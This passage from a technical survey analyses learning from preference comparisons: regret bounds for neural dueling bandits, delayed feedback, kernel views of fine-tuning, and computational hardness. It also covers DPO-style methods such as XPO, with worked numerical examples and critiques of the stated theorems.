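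The learner also needs to know how uncertain it is about the difference between two rewards. It collects the feature differences of past pairs in $V_t=\frac\lambda\alpha I+\sum_{i<t}z_iz_i^\top$ and computes

$$u_t(x,x')=\sqrt{\tfrac{\lambda}{\alpha}\;z^\top V_t^{-1}z}.$$

If $\lambda/\alpha=2$ and $z$ has length 1, the uncertainty is 1 before any data and 0.14 after 100 comparisons of the same pair. After those comparisons, a pair whose feature difference has inner product 0.9 with the first pair's has an uncertainty of 0.45, and an unrelated pair still has an uncertainty of 1.

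The first response, $x_1$, has the highest predicted reward. In the upper-confidence-bound version, NDB-UCB, the second response $x_2$ maximizes $h(x;\theta_t)+\nu\,u_t(x,x_1)$, where $u_t(x,x_1)$ is the uncertainty of $x$ relative to $x_1$ and $\nu$ is its weight. Suppose $\nu=1$ and response A has the highest prediction, 0.5. Response B has a prediction of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.05 relative to A, for an optimistic value of 0.45. Response C has a prediction of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.6, for a value of 0.7, so the judge compares A with C. Without C, the highest value would be A's own 0.5, since A has no uncertainty relative to itself, and the algorithm would pair A with itself and learn nothing.

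The Thompson sampling version, NDB-TS, chooses the first response in the same way. To choose the second, it samples each response's lead over $x_1$ from a normal distribution with the predicted lead as its mean and $\nu u_t$ as its standard deviation, then picks the response with the largest sampled lead.

### The regret theorem

Verma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the predicted difference between any two rewards is off by at most $\nu u_t$, plus a small linearization error. Ignoring that error, let $x^*$ be the best response and $f$ the true reward. Then

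$$f(x^*)-f(x_1)\le h(x^*)-h(x_1)+\nu u_t(x^*,x_1)\le h(x_2)-h(x_1)+\nu u_t(x_2,x_1)\le\nu u_t(x_2,x_1).$$

The second step holds because $x_2$ has the highest optimistic value, and the last because $x_1$ has the highest prediction. A similar calculation bounds the shortfall of $x_2$ by $2\nu u_t(x_2,x_1)$, so the average shortfall of the two responses is at most $1.5\,\nu u_t(x_2,x_1)$. This bound depends on the uncertainty of the same pair that the judge compares. PbOP has to search for the most uncertain pair to get this property.

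Each uncertain pair raises the determinant of $V_t$, so the squared uncertainties add up to the order of $\tilde d$ over all rounds, and the uncertainties themselves to at most the order of $\sqrt{T\tilde d}$. Since $\nu$ also grows with $\sqrt{\tilde d}$, the regret of both algorithms is

$$\tilde O\left(\Big(\frac{\sqrt{\tilde d}}{\alpha}+B\sqrt{\frac\lambda\alpha}\Big)\sqrt{T\tilde d}\right),$$

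where $B$ bounds the size of the weight change that turns the initial network into the true reward, in the linear approximation.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, so $\alpha$ is 0.105 for the logistic link. It also assumes that the kernel matrix of all $TK$ inputs has no eigenvalue below some $\lambda_0>0$. A linear model in the gradient features can then reproduce any rewards on these finitely many inputs, so a separate realizability assumption is unnecessary. However, $B$ can grow with $T$ if the reward varies in directions where the kernel's eigenvalues are small.

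Finally, the network has to be wide enough for the linear approximation to hold in every round. Of the four conditions on the width, the strictest in typical cases is

$$\frac{m}{(\log m)^3}\ge C\,\frac{T^{14}L^{21}L_\mu^6}{\alpha^3\lambda^{11}},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant, $L$ is the number of weight matrices and $L_\mu$ is the largest slope of the link, $1/4$ here. For 1,000 rounds, $T^{14}$ alone is $10^{42}$. With two hidden layers ($L=3$), $\lambda=1$ and $C=1$, the condition requires about $5\times10^{57}$ units per layer. A larger $\lambda$ relaxes it, but the regret bound has a term that grows with $\sqrt\lambda$.

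### Experiments with 50 units per layer

Verma and colleagues tested both algorithms on two artificial rewards, $10\langle x,\theta\rangle^2$ and $\cos(3\langle x,\theta\rangle)$, where $\theta$ is a hidden random vector. Each round offered five responses with five random features, and a simulated Bradley–Terry judge compared the two chosen responses. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units and trained for 50 gradient steps every 20 rounds. Averaged over 20 runs, both neural algorithms had lower regret than three linear ones, whose regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Regret rose with the number of responses and the number of features.

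The linear methods could not have succeeded on these problems. Both rewards are the same at $x$ and $-x$, and the features are symmetric around zero, so no linear function correlates with either reward. The comparison shows that a network can learn a reward that linear functions of the features can't express, although a linear model in the 15 products of two features would have contained the quadratic reward exactly. It is weaker evidence for the exploration method, since the main comparison includes no neural learner that just picks the responses with the highest predictions.

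The algorithm in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. It recomputes the gradient features at the current weights in every round, and its penalty pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards $\theta_0$. It fixes $\nu$ at 1, a value Verma and colleagues tuned for the linear methods, whereas the theorem's formula gives about 14 with $\tilde d=10$, $B=1$ and 95% confidence. The quadratic reward averages 5.6 and can reach 250, far outside the range from $-1$ to 1. For 50 units, the theorem's bound on the linearization error after 1,000 rounds is about 280,000 with its constant set to 1.

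### Choosing the prompts as well

A developer who collects preference data can choose which prompts to label. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, add this choice in an algorithm called Neural-ADB. It picks the prompt that has the most uncertain pair of responses, then chooses two different responses in the same way as NDB-UCB or NDB-TS. Their theorem bounds the shortfall of the final policy on its worst prompt, instead of the loss during learning, by

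$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{\tilde d/T}\big).$$

They cite an earlier result that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a shortfall that doesn't shrink with more data.

The stated rate improves on earlier active methods by a factor of about $\sqrt{\tilde d\log T}$, but the proof doesn't seem to support it. The improvement relies on the smallest eigenvalue of $V_T$ growing in proportion to $T$. After $T$ comparisons, $V_T$ includes at most $T$ feature differences, while a network wide enough for the theory has far more than $T$ weights. Some direction therefore has no contribution from the data, and the smallest eigenvalue is still $\lambda/\alpha$. Neural-ADB's analysis also treats slow growth of $\tilde d$ as a consequence of great width, citing earlier work on neural dueling bandits that only assumes slow growth. Greater width brings the gradient features closer to those of the infinite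 network, but the number of directions they occupy still depends on the data.

The experiments used 20 features, ten responses and again 50 units per layer, and the competing methods included neural ones. Over ten runs, the UCB version had the lowest regret and the lowest average shortfall on all three artificial rewards. It also had the lowest worst-prompt shortfall, the quantity in the theorem, on the quadratic and sine rewards, but not on the cosine reward.

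### Answers that come late

People take time to answer, and some never do. In *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let each answer arrive after a random delay and discard it if it takes more than $M$ rounds. The learner knows the probability $\rho$ that an answer arrives in time. Their loss function treats a missing answer as a defeat for the first response and compensates by weighting each win that arrives by $1/\rho$. If the first response wins 60% of the time and 80% of answers arrive, the learner sees a win in 48% of rounds, and dividing 0.48 by 0.8 recovers the 60%. The correction is too small for the latest $M$ rounds because some of their answers are still to come.

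Wang, Lu and colleagues summarize the effect as a factor of $M/\rho$ on the regret bound of Verma and colleagues. This factor is 25 for $M=20$ and $\rho=0.8$. In the more detailed form of their theorem, however, $M$ appears only in a separate term, which they divide by the width of the network. This term is negligible at the widths that the theory requires, so the delay multiplies the bound by only $1/\rho$, or 1.25.

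The experiments compare the weighted method with one that trains only on the answers that have arrived and one that fills in missing answers with the network's own predictions. The weighted method had the lowest regret on quadratic and cubic rewards, and did best on average over 29 tasks in which the learner searched 500 candidate prompts for the one that makes a language model most accurate. Its advantage over training only on the answers that have arrived is surprising, because the delays in this setting don't depend on the answers, so leaving out missing answers makes the sample smaller but doesn't bias it.

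### When the effective dimension grows too fast

For the regret bound to grow more slowly than $T$, $\tilde d$ has to grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Verma and colleagues assume this. In *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) prove that it can fail for the two neural algorithms with numerical rewards on which NDB-UCB and NDB-TS build. An adversary who fixes the inputs and the reward function in advance can make both regret bounds grow at least in proportion to $T$. (The result concerns the bounds. The algorithms' actual regret might still be small.)

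The theorem's own assumptions already pull in opposite directions. If $\lambda_0$ stays fixed as the rounds go by, every round adds new directions, and for a wide network

$$\tilde d\ge T(K-1)\log\Big(1+\frac{\alpha K\lambda_0}{\lambda}\Big).$$

With five responses, $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda_0=0.01$, this is $0.021\,T$, and the regret bound grows as $T^{1.5}$. To avoid this growth rate, $\lambda_0$ must shrink as $T$ grows, but another width condition is proportional to $1/\lambda_0^4$.

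As with the eluder dimension of a kernel class, the growth of $\tilde d$ depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. If the $i$-th eigenvalue for $T$ inputs is about $T/i^\beta$, the log-determinant is of order $T^{1/\beta}$, so the regret bound is useful only for $\beta>2$. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the NTK of a ReLU network has $\beta=d/(d-1)$, which is below 2 for $d>2$. With 20 dimensions, $\tilde d$ grows as $T^{0.95}$. Real prompts and responses are not spread evenly, and if they vary in only a few directions, $\tilde d$ can stay small.

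Even then, the constants are large. With $\lambda=1$ and feature differences of length 1, the leading term of the bound is about $20\,\tilde d\sqrt T$, while the regret can't exceed $2T$. If each round has two responses and all feature differences point in the same direction, $\tilde d$ is 4.7 after 1,000 rounds, and the bound becomes informative only after about 3,600. If the differences are instead spread evenly over 20 directions, the bound becomes informative only after about four million rounds.

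Deb and colleagues propose a way to avoid the effective dimension. The network predicts each option's numerical outcome, and the learner picks each option with a probability that falls as its predicted shortfall grows. Regret then depends on how well the network predicts the outcomes in sequence. They show that adding a small random perturbation to the predictions reduces the prediction regret to order $\log T$, which gives a bandit regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors.

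This argument seems to need noiseless outcomes, because it relies on the network fitting all $T$ outcomes perfectly in hindsight. If the outcomes are fair coin flips, such a fit has zero loss, but no forecaster can do better than predict one half, at an average loss of $1/8$ per round. The prediction regret then grows in proportion to $T$ and is at least 125 after 1,000 rounds. A judge's answers are noisy in the same way, so the bound does not carry over directly to duels.

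### Whether real training behaves like a kernel

A kernel method can't adapt its features to the task. The NTK of a randomly initialized network treats all input directions alike, so it has to learn 210 coefficients to learn a quadratic reward of 20 input variables. If the reward depends on only one direction, a network whose features can change can find that direction by learning only 20 numbers. Verma and colleagues let the features change in their experiments by recomputing the gradients at the current weights, but the theorem doesn't cover any benefit from this.

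Reward models, however, start from a pretrained language model. If pretraining has produced suitable features, further training may barely need to change them. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) examine this possibility in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They say training shows kernel behaviour if each step changes the predictions as the linear approximation implies and the gradients stay close to their values before fine-tuning. The kernel is computed from the gradients at the pretrained weights, so it reflects what the model learned in pretraining. Earlier work found that such a kernel comes within six percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning on several image tasks.

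Malladi and colleagues compared kernels with fine-tuning on 14 language tasks. The kernel performed well only when a prompt turned the task into filling in a blank, for example by adding "This is" and a blank to a film review and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". In those cases, a fixed kernel could often describe how fine-tuning proceeded. They argue that because the model learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, a sufficiently wide model already solves the task almost perfectly, so the loss gradient is small and the features barely change.

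Malladi and colleagues note that their condition for kernel behaviour can't hold if a new output head starts from random weights, as a reward model's usually does. A reward model that read its score from the probability of a word such as "good" would come closer to meeting the condition.

The amount of training matters too. Malladi and colleagues aim to explain fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, and cite experiments in which kernels of randomly initialized networks did well with hundreds of examples but fell behind on standard tasks. Preference datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Most language models are also trained with the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Malladi and colleagues derive a kernel for its early phase, when Adam mostly follows the sign of each gradient, and cite a proof by Littwin and Yang (2023) that no kernel can describe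 Adam in general when batches are large, for instance late in training.

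## Computational hardness and algorithms that use only standard training

Kernel theory describes networks trained by ordinary gradient descent, but most of the other guarantees assume that the learner can search exactly through a confidence set, all policies, or both jointly. Some of these searches are provably hard, and no efficient method is known for others. Several algorithms avoid these searches, one of them by adding a single term to a standard training loss.

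### Which steps are hard

Planning is easy when the learner knows a reward for every step. A task with 10 states, two actions and 20 steps has $2^{200}$ (about $1.6\times10^{60}$) deterministic policies, but dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, finds the best one with about 4,000 multiplications.

A reward that depends on the whole trajectory can make planning NP-hard, so a fast planning method would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Suppose a response consists of $H$ yes-or-no tokens and its reward is the fraction of conditions it satisfies, where each condition has three parts, such as "token 3 is yes, or token 8 is no, or token 20 is yes". If $k$ of a condition's parts hold, then $1-\mathrm{relu}(1-k)$ is 1 when $k$ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, so a small network can compute this reward with one ReLU unit per condition. But finding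 a response that satisfies every condition is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. FREEHAND's planning step can therefore be hard even when its confidence set contains only the true reward. Learning from comparisons doesn't make the problem easier, because a program that knows the conditions could answer the comparisons itself.

For rewards that add up over steps, the difficulty depends on whether the learner is optimistic or pessimistic. Suppose each of $H$ steps offers two actions, and the first action at step $h$ earns an unknown amount $\theta_h$. Let $x_h$ be a policy's probability of taking that action minus one half, so that $x$ describes how the policy differs from a reference that flips coins. If the confidence set is an ellipsoid around an estimate $\hat\theta$, the policy's lead over the reference lies between

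$$\langle x,\hat\theta\rangle-\rho\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\langle x,\hat\theta\rangle+\rho\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x},$$

where $V$ collects the past comparisons and $\rho$ is the radius. A pessimistic learner maximizes the lower limit. This function is concave, so standard convex optimization finds the best policy. An optimistic learner maximizes the upper limit, which is convex and has its maximum at one of the $2^H$ corners of the box of possible $x$. With $\hat\theta=0$ and a suitable $V$, finding that corner means splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. This is the max-cut problem, which is also NP-hard.

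Several online algorithms look for the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain, which leads to the same maximization. In *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) say only that it is unclear how to implement this step, because dynamic programming doesn't apply. They say the same about keeping a set of policies that might still be the best, as PbOP does. That set can be exponentially large even with finitely many states and actions, but a set that large may still have a short description. For richer function classes, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) cite a 2018 result by Dann and colleagues in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that the usual optimistic methods are intractable in general.

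However, a learning problem can be easy even if one algorithm for it contains a hard step.

### Random rewards in place of optimistic ones

Wu and Sun prove this for linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action. Tasks with finitely many states and actions are a special case. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood and then adds Gaussian noise, with more noise in directions that past comparisons give little information about. The noisy weights assign a reward to every step, so the learner can plan by dynamic programming.

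An exploration bonus doesn't have this property, because comparisons are between whole trajectories. Suppose a step with features $v$ is always followed by one with features $-v$. The two rewards cancel, so the trajectory's total reward is certain even though comparisons never reveal the reward of either step. Separate bonuses for the two steps would add two large uncertainties, whereas the random errors in the two rewards cancel exactly.

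PR-LSVI also adds noise to its estimates of future value, which makes it explore the transitions. It then compares a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous episode's policy. Since the older policy doesn't depend on the new noise, the learner is optimistic about the difference with at least a constant probability, which is enough for the proof. It queries the judge only if the difference between the two trajectories' rewards would vary by more than $\epsilon$ on average between two reward functions drawn from the noise distribution. The learner can estimate this variation by drawing many reward functions, so it never has to search a confidence set.

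With high probability, the regret over $T$ episodes and the number of questions are at most

$$\tilde O\big(\epsilon\,T\sqrt d+d^3H^{5/2}\gamma\sqrt T+d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde O\big(d^4\gamma^4/\epsilon^2\big),$$

where $\gamma=\sqrt{\kappa+B^2}$ and $B$ bounds the length of the reward weights. For the logistic link every step takes polynomial time, including the maximum-likelihood fit, which is a convex problem for linear rewards. The exponents are large, though. With ten features, five steps and $B=5$, the last term of the regret is about $5\times10^{15}$, ignoring constants. The regret can't exceed 10 per episode, so the bound is vacuous for the first $5\times10^{14}$ episodes.

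A smaller threshold $\epsilon$ lowers the regret but requires more questions. If $\epsilon=T^{-b}$ with $b$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$, the regret grows as $T^{1-b}$ and the number of questions as $T^{2b}$. For a million episodes, ignoring all other factors, $b=\tfrac12$ gives a regret of 1,000 and a million questions, while $b=\tfrac14$ gives a regret of about 32,000 and 1,000 questions. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues which implies that these powers of $T$ cannot be improved.

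For nonlinear classes, Wu and Sun propose PbTS, which draws a reward and a transition model from the posterior and plans for them as if they were true. The reward part of its average regret is of order

$$\kappa\,d_1\sqrt{T\log\mathcal N_{[\,]}},$$

where $d_1$ is a variant of the eluder dimension that adds up absolute instead of squared differences. It is never larger than the usual one. Unlike Feng and Fu's bound for posterior sampling, this one measures only the class of reward differences and not every mixture of candidates that a posterior could produce, so a finite class stays finite. But $d_1$ is still exponential for ReLU units, because each unit in the packing argument is exactly zero at all the other vectors. The computational problem has also moved into the posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Wu and Sun point to bootstrapping, which trains several models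 on resampled data, as an approximation that has worked well in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their theorem doesn't cover it.

### Regression when there are few responses

For contextual dueling bandits with $A$ responses per prompt, Saha and Krishnamurthy, and later Sekhari and colleagues, developed algorithms that use a regression routine instead of a confidence set. According to Wu and Sun, the algorithms of Sekhari and colleagues have low regret, are computationally tractable and make few preference queries.

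A simple version can draw both responses independently from

$$p(a)=\frac{1}{\lambda+2\gamma\big(\max_b\hat f(b)-\hat f(a)\big)},$$

where $\hat f$ is the current estimate of the reward, $\gamma$ controls how strongly the learner favours high estimates, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\gamma=50$ and three responses whose estimates are 0, 0.1 and 0.5 below the best, the probabilities are 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. Deb and colleagues use a rule of this type for numerical outcomes. For such outcomes, a standard calculation bounds the expected shortfall of a response by

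$$\frac A\gamma+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[(\hat f(a)-f^*(a))^2\big].$$

Comparisons don't reveal the overall level of $f^*$, but the shortfall doesn't depend on it, so we can shift $f^*$ until the average error under $p$ is zero. The average squared error is then half the average squared error in the predicted difference between two independent draws, and comparisons test that predicted difference. If these squared errors add up to $R$ over $T$ rounds, the best $\gamma$ gives each of the two draws a total regret of at most $\sqrt{2ATR}$.

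For a finite class of $N$ rewards, a suitable online forecaster keeps $R$ at order $\kappa^2\log N$. The regret is then of order $\kappa\sqrt{AT\log N}$, which depends on the number of responses $A$ instead of the eluder dimension. This bound works well when there are five possible responses, but it is useless for the $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

### Replacing the confidence set by a penalty

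FREEHAND looks for the worst reward among those whose log-likelihood is within a slack of the best. Zhan and colleagues propose a practical version that replaces this constraint with a penalty, a step known as Lagrangian relaxation. Write $\mathrm{lead}_r(\pi)$ for the expected reward of $\pi$ minus that of the reference distribution, and $L(r)$ for the negative log-likelihood of the judge's answers. The relaxed problem is

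$$\max_\pi\min_r\ \big(\mathrm{lead}_r(\pi)+\lambda L(r)\big).$$

A policy network climbs this objective while a reward network descends it. Both gradients need only sampled trajectories and one comparison at a time. (In the formulas of Zhan and colleagues, the policy gradient lacks a logarithm, and the gradient from one comparison lacks a factor $N$ unless $\lambda$ absorbs it.)

Zhan and colleagues state no guarantee for the relaxed problem, and it isn't equivalent to the original. Suppose the slack is 9.9 and three rewards give some policy the following leads:

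| | Log-likelihood below the best | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0 | 0.3 |
| $r_2$ | 9 | 0 |
| $r_3$ | 20 | $-0.5$ |

The constraint excludes $r_3$, so the worst remaining reward is $r_2$. No value of $\lambda$ selects $r_2$. For $\lambda$ below 0.04 the minimum is at $r_3$, which the data rule out, and for $\lambda$ above 0.04 it is at $r_1$, which involves no pessimism.

Even so, an exact solution of the relaxed problem satisfies the same bound as FREEHAND. Let $\hat\pi$ be that solution and $\pi_{\rm tar}$ the policy to match. Since the minimum over rewards is at least as high for $\hat\pi$ as for $\pi_{\rm tar}$, the true shortfall of $\hat\pi$ is at most

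$$\max_r\Big(\mathrm{lead}_{r^*}(\pi_{\rm tar})-\mathrm{lead}_r(\pi_{\rm tar})-\lambda\big(L(r)-L(r^*)\big)\Big).$$

Let $D$ be the typical error of $r$ in predicting the judge's answers. A candidate can underrate the target's lead by at most $C_r\kappa D$. By the likelihood lemma that Zhan and colleagues use, its loss must exceed that of the truth by at least $ND^2/c-\log(\mathcal N_{[\,]}/\delta)$. The shortfall is therefore at most

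$$\max_D\Big(C_r\kappa D-\frac{\lambda N D^2}{c}\Big)+\lambda\log\frac{\mathcal N_{[\,]}}{\delta}=\frac{c\,C_r^2\kappa^2}{4\lambda N}+\lambda\log\frac{\mathcal N_{[\,]}}{\delta}.$$

The best $\lambda$ gives exactly the bound of FREEHAND's theorem. The relaxation does not guarantee that gradient steps reach the solution. In max–min problems, they can circle it forever, even for an objective as simple as the product of two numbers.

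### Turning the reward into a policy

With a KL penalty, the learner can avoid the two-player problem altogether. Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on the fact that a reward $r$ equals the scaled log ratio between its best policy $\pi_r$ and the reference model $\pi_0$, up to a constant for each prompt. That constant is the highest penalized value under $r$,

$$V_r=\frac1\eta\log\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}.$$

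It cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so the negative log-likelihood of the judge's answers, which is the DPO loss $L_{\rm DPO}$, depends only on the policy. Averaging $r(y)=\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+V_r$ over a reference distribution of responses also gives

$$V_r-\mathbb E_{\rm ref}[r]=-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim{\rm ref}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

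The left side is the highest penalized lead any policy can achieve under $r$, so computing it seems to require planning, but computing the right side takes only the log probabilities of some reference responses. Suppose $\pi_0$ chooses A and B equally often, $\eta=1$, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. The best policy picks B with probability 0.269, and its penalized lead over always choosing B is $-\log(0.269/0.5)=0.62$. The learner can compute that number from how much the policy lowers B's probability relative to $\pi_0$.

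Now add the KL penalty to the relaxed FREEHAND problem and let the reward player move first. The policy's best reply has the value above, so the whole problem becomes one minimization over policies:

$$\min_\pi\Big(\lambda\,L_{\rm DPO}(\pi)-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim{\rm ref}}[\log\pi(y)]\Big).$$

The second term is the loss of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses. Zhihan Liu and colleagues (2024) call the SFT loss an adversarial regularizer because it replaces an adversary that chooses the worst plausible reward. If the reference responses are the preferred ones in the dataset, the method is ordinary DPO with an added SFT loss on those responses.

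Swapping the order of the maximization and minimization preserves the guarantee when the reward class is convex, meaning that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. Linear rewards with bounded weights satisfy this condition, but the set of functions that one network can represent generally doesn't. The guarantee for the max–min problem therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a transformer, even if training finds the exact minimum. The concentrability coefficient also remains in the bound, because imitating the reference can't supply comparisons missing from the data.

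Another offline method changes the penalty itself. Under a KL penalty, a response whose reward is overestimated by $1$ becomes $e^\eta$ times as likely relative to the others, or about 22,000 times for $\eta=10$. Chi-squared preference optimization, by Audrey Huang and colleagues, adds a penalty on the squared ratio $z=\pi/\pi_0$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb E_\pi|\hat r-r^*|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[z^2]\;\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[(\hat r-r^*)^2]},$$

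so if the comparisons come from $\pi_0$, the squared ratio measures how much a policy can magnify the errors that remain on the data. With equal weights on the two penalties and half the average squared ratio in the new one, the optimal policy satisfies $\eta r(y)=z+\log z$ plus a constant. In training, $z+\log z$ simply takes the place of $\log z$ in the DPO loss. For $\eta=10$, a response with a reward 1 above that of a response with $z=1$ now has a ratio of only 8.8. The milder increase protects against overestimated rewards, but it also limits how far the learner can move towards a response that really is better and that $\pi_0$ rarely gives.

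### XPO: the same term with the opposite sign

For online learning, Xie and colleagues reverse the sign of the SFT term and obtain optimism. In each round of Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the learner draws one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from $\pi_0$, and has the judge compare them. It then chooses the policy that minimizes

$$L_{\rm DPO}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

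The first term rewards agreement with the judge. The second favours policies that make the reference responses unlikely. By the identity above, these are the policies whose implied rewards give a large lead over the reference.

An example with two responses shows how XPO differs from ordinary DPO. Let A be worth 1 and B be worth 0, and suppose $\pi_0$ chooses A with probability $e^{-\eta/2}$. The best penalized value is about one half, while the value of $\pi_0$ is almost zero. Until A appears in a sample, every pair contains two Bs, and the DPO loss is the same for every policy. A learner that stays at $\pi_0$ therefore waits about $\tfrac12e^{\eta/2}$ rounds to see A, which is 74 rounds for $\eta=10$, 11,000 for $\eta=20$ and 36 billion for $\eta=50$. The extra term in XPO breaks the tie immediately by moving probability from B to A, and the next pair is informative.

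Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy. For every $\eta$ above about 11.5, there is a two-response problem on which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12e^{\eta/8}$ rounds is at least $1/8$ below the best. The same example suggests that the greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues also needs some factor exponential in $\eta$, at least if it breaks ties unfavourably.

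The theorem for XPO has no such factor. Suppose trajectory rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the policy class $\Pi$ contains the optimal penalized policy, and $|\log(\pi/\pi_0)|$ is at most $\eta V_{\max}$ for every policy in the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the best policy that XPO finds in $T$ rounds is within order

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\rm cov}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}$$

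of the optimum. Here $C_{\rm cov}$ is coverability, which asks how well the best possible data distribution would cover all policies. It is at most 2 in the example, however rarely $\pi_0$ chooses A. The proof compares the error of each policy on its own responses with its error on all earlier responses, and coverability limits how often the first can be large while the second is small.

For a language model with nine billion 16-bit weights, $\log|\Pi|$ is again about $10^{11}$. With $R_{\max}=V_{\max}=1$ and $C_{\rm cov}=1$, its smallest possible value, the bound becomes informative only after $2\times10^{13}$ comparisons, ignoring constants and the other logarithms. XPO avoids searching through a confidence set, but its guarantee still requires more comparisons for a larger policy class.

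It also doesn't remove all of the computational difficulty. Take policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y)\propto e^{\eta\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle}$, with the whole response as one action. The DPO loss is convex in $\theta$, and so is the SFT term in the pessimistic method. Optimism reverses the sign of that term, which makes it concave, and the sum is no longer convex. Optimism is harder than pessimism here for the same reason as in the max-cut example. Xie and colleagues expect the minimization to become more difficult as the KL penalty weakens, which is also when deliberate exploration matters most. With a suitable $\alpha$, their objective then approaches the standard optimistic one. Unlike that older objective, XPO's loss is differentiable in every term, so one can at least run gradient descent on a language model.

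They did so with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in three rounds with a large batch of pairs in each. Another model acted as the judge. The DPO baseline used the same procedure with $\alpha=0$, so only the extra term differed. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard score how often an automatic judge prefers a model's answers, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
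|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| Earlier model, four times as many responses | 31.70 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

XPO leads DPO by about two points on each chat benchmark. Xie and colleagues warn that retraining with another random seed can change these scores by three to four points, so one run per method can't establish that the extra term helped. After the first round, XPO was slightly behind on both benchmarks. The experiment mainly shows that the loss is practical to train with and doesn't damage the model.

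### When transitions are random

DPO applies unchanged when a response is treated as a sequence of tokens. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best penalized value after choosing token $a$ in state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ the best penalized value before choosing. At each token, $\tfrac1\eta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ equals $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the token's reward plus the value of the next state. When these log-ratios are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value at the prompt.

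This cancellation requires the action to determine the next state. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. The policy gives the action the same log probability in both cases, although one trajectory earns 1 more than the other. Xie and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to deterministic transitions, an assumption that holds for text generation but not for most robots.

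In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) allow random transitions and give the learner only one number, at the end of each trajectory. They also extend the method to comparisons. Their algorithm chooses a value function and a reward function together by maximizing the predicted value at the start minus two losses. One loss measures how badly the rewards fit the observed outcomes, and the other measures how badly the values fit the rewards. If the function classes have about $d$ parameters, the algorithm needs on the order of $C_{\rm cov}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, with no condition on the structure of the rewards. However, it requires Bellman completeness, and the second loss itself contains a minimization, so the learner must again solve a max–min problem.

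Chen, Jia and colleagues show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring optimistically under it can fail, however long the learner continues. This approach would be more convenient and is closer to how developers organize RLHF, but an error in the fitted reward can keep the learner in a region where its trajectories never reveal the error. With deterministic transitions, they can simplify their method by using differences between successive values as the reward model, much as DPO uses log probabilities. The method then needs neither completeness nor the inner minimization.

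Some problems with outcome feedback need exponentially many samples, whatever the algorithm. Chen, Jia and colleagues give an example with two steps, known transitions and rewards that are increasing functions of a linear score in $d$ dimensions. A learner that sees both step rewards needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, while one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in $d$. The leaky ReLU identity from the discussion of the eluder dimension shows how this can happen. Suppose the first step's reward is $\mathrm{leaky}(z)$ and the second's is $a\,\mathrm{leaky}(-z)$, where $z$ is a linear score of the first action. Either reward alone reveals the direction of the score, but their sum is a multiple of $\mathrm{relu}(z)$, which can be zero almost everywhere. When judges compare whole trajectories, their feedback depends only on such sums.

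### What the base model contributes

XPO's bound on the number of comparisons doesn't require that $\pi_0$ already produce good responses, but the amount of computation needed can depend on whether it does. In the satisfiability example, a learner that knows the conditions needs no comparisons but may still have no fast way to find a good response. If $\pi_0$ gives a perfect response one time in 100, however, about 100 draws are enough to find one. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies this computational role of the base model.

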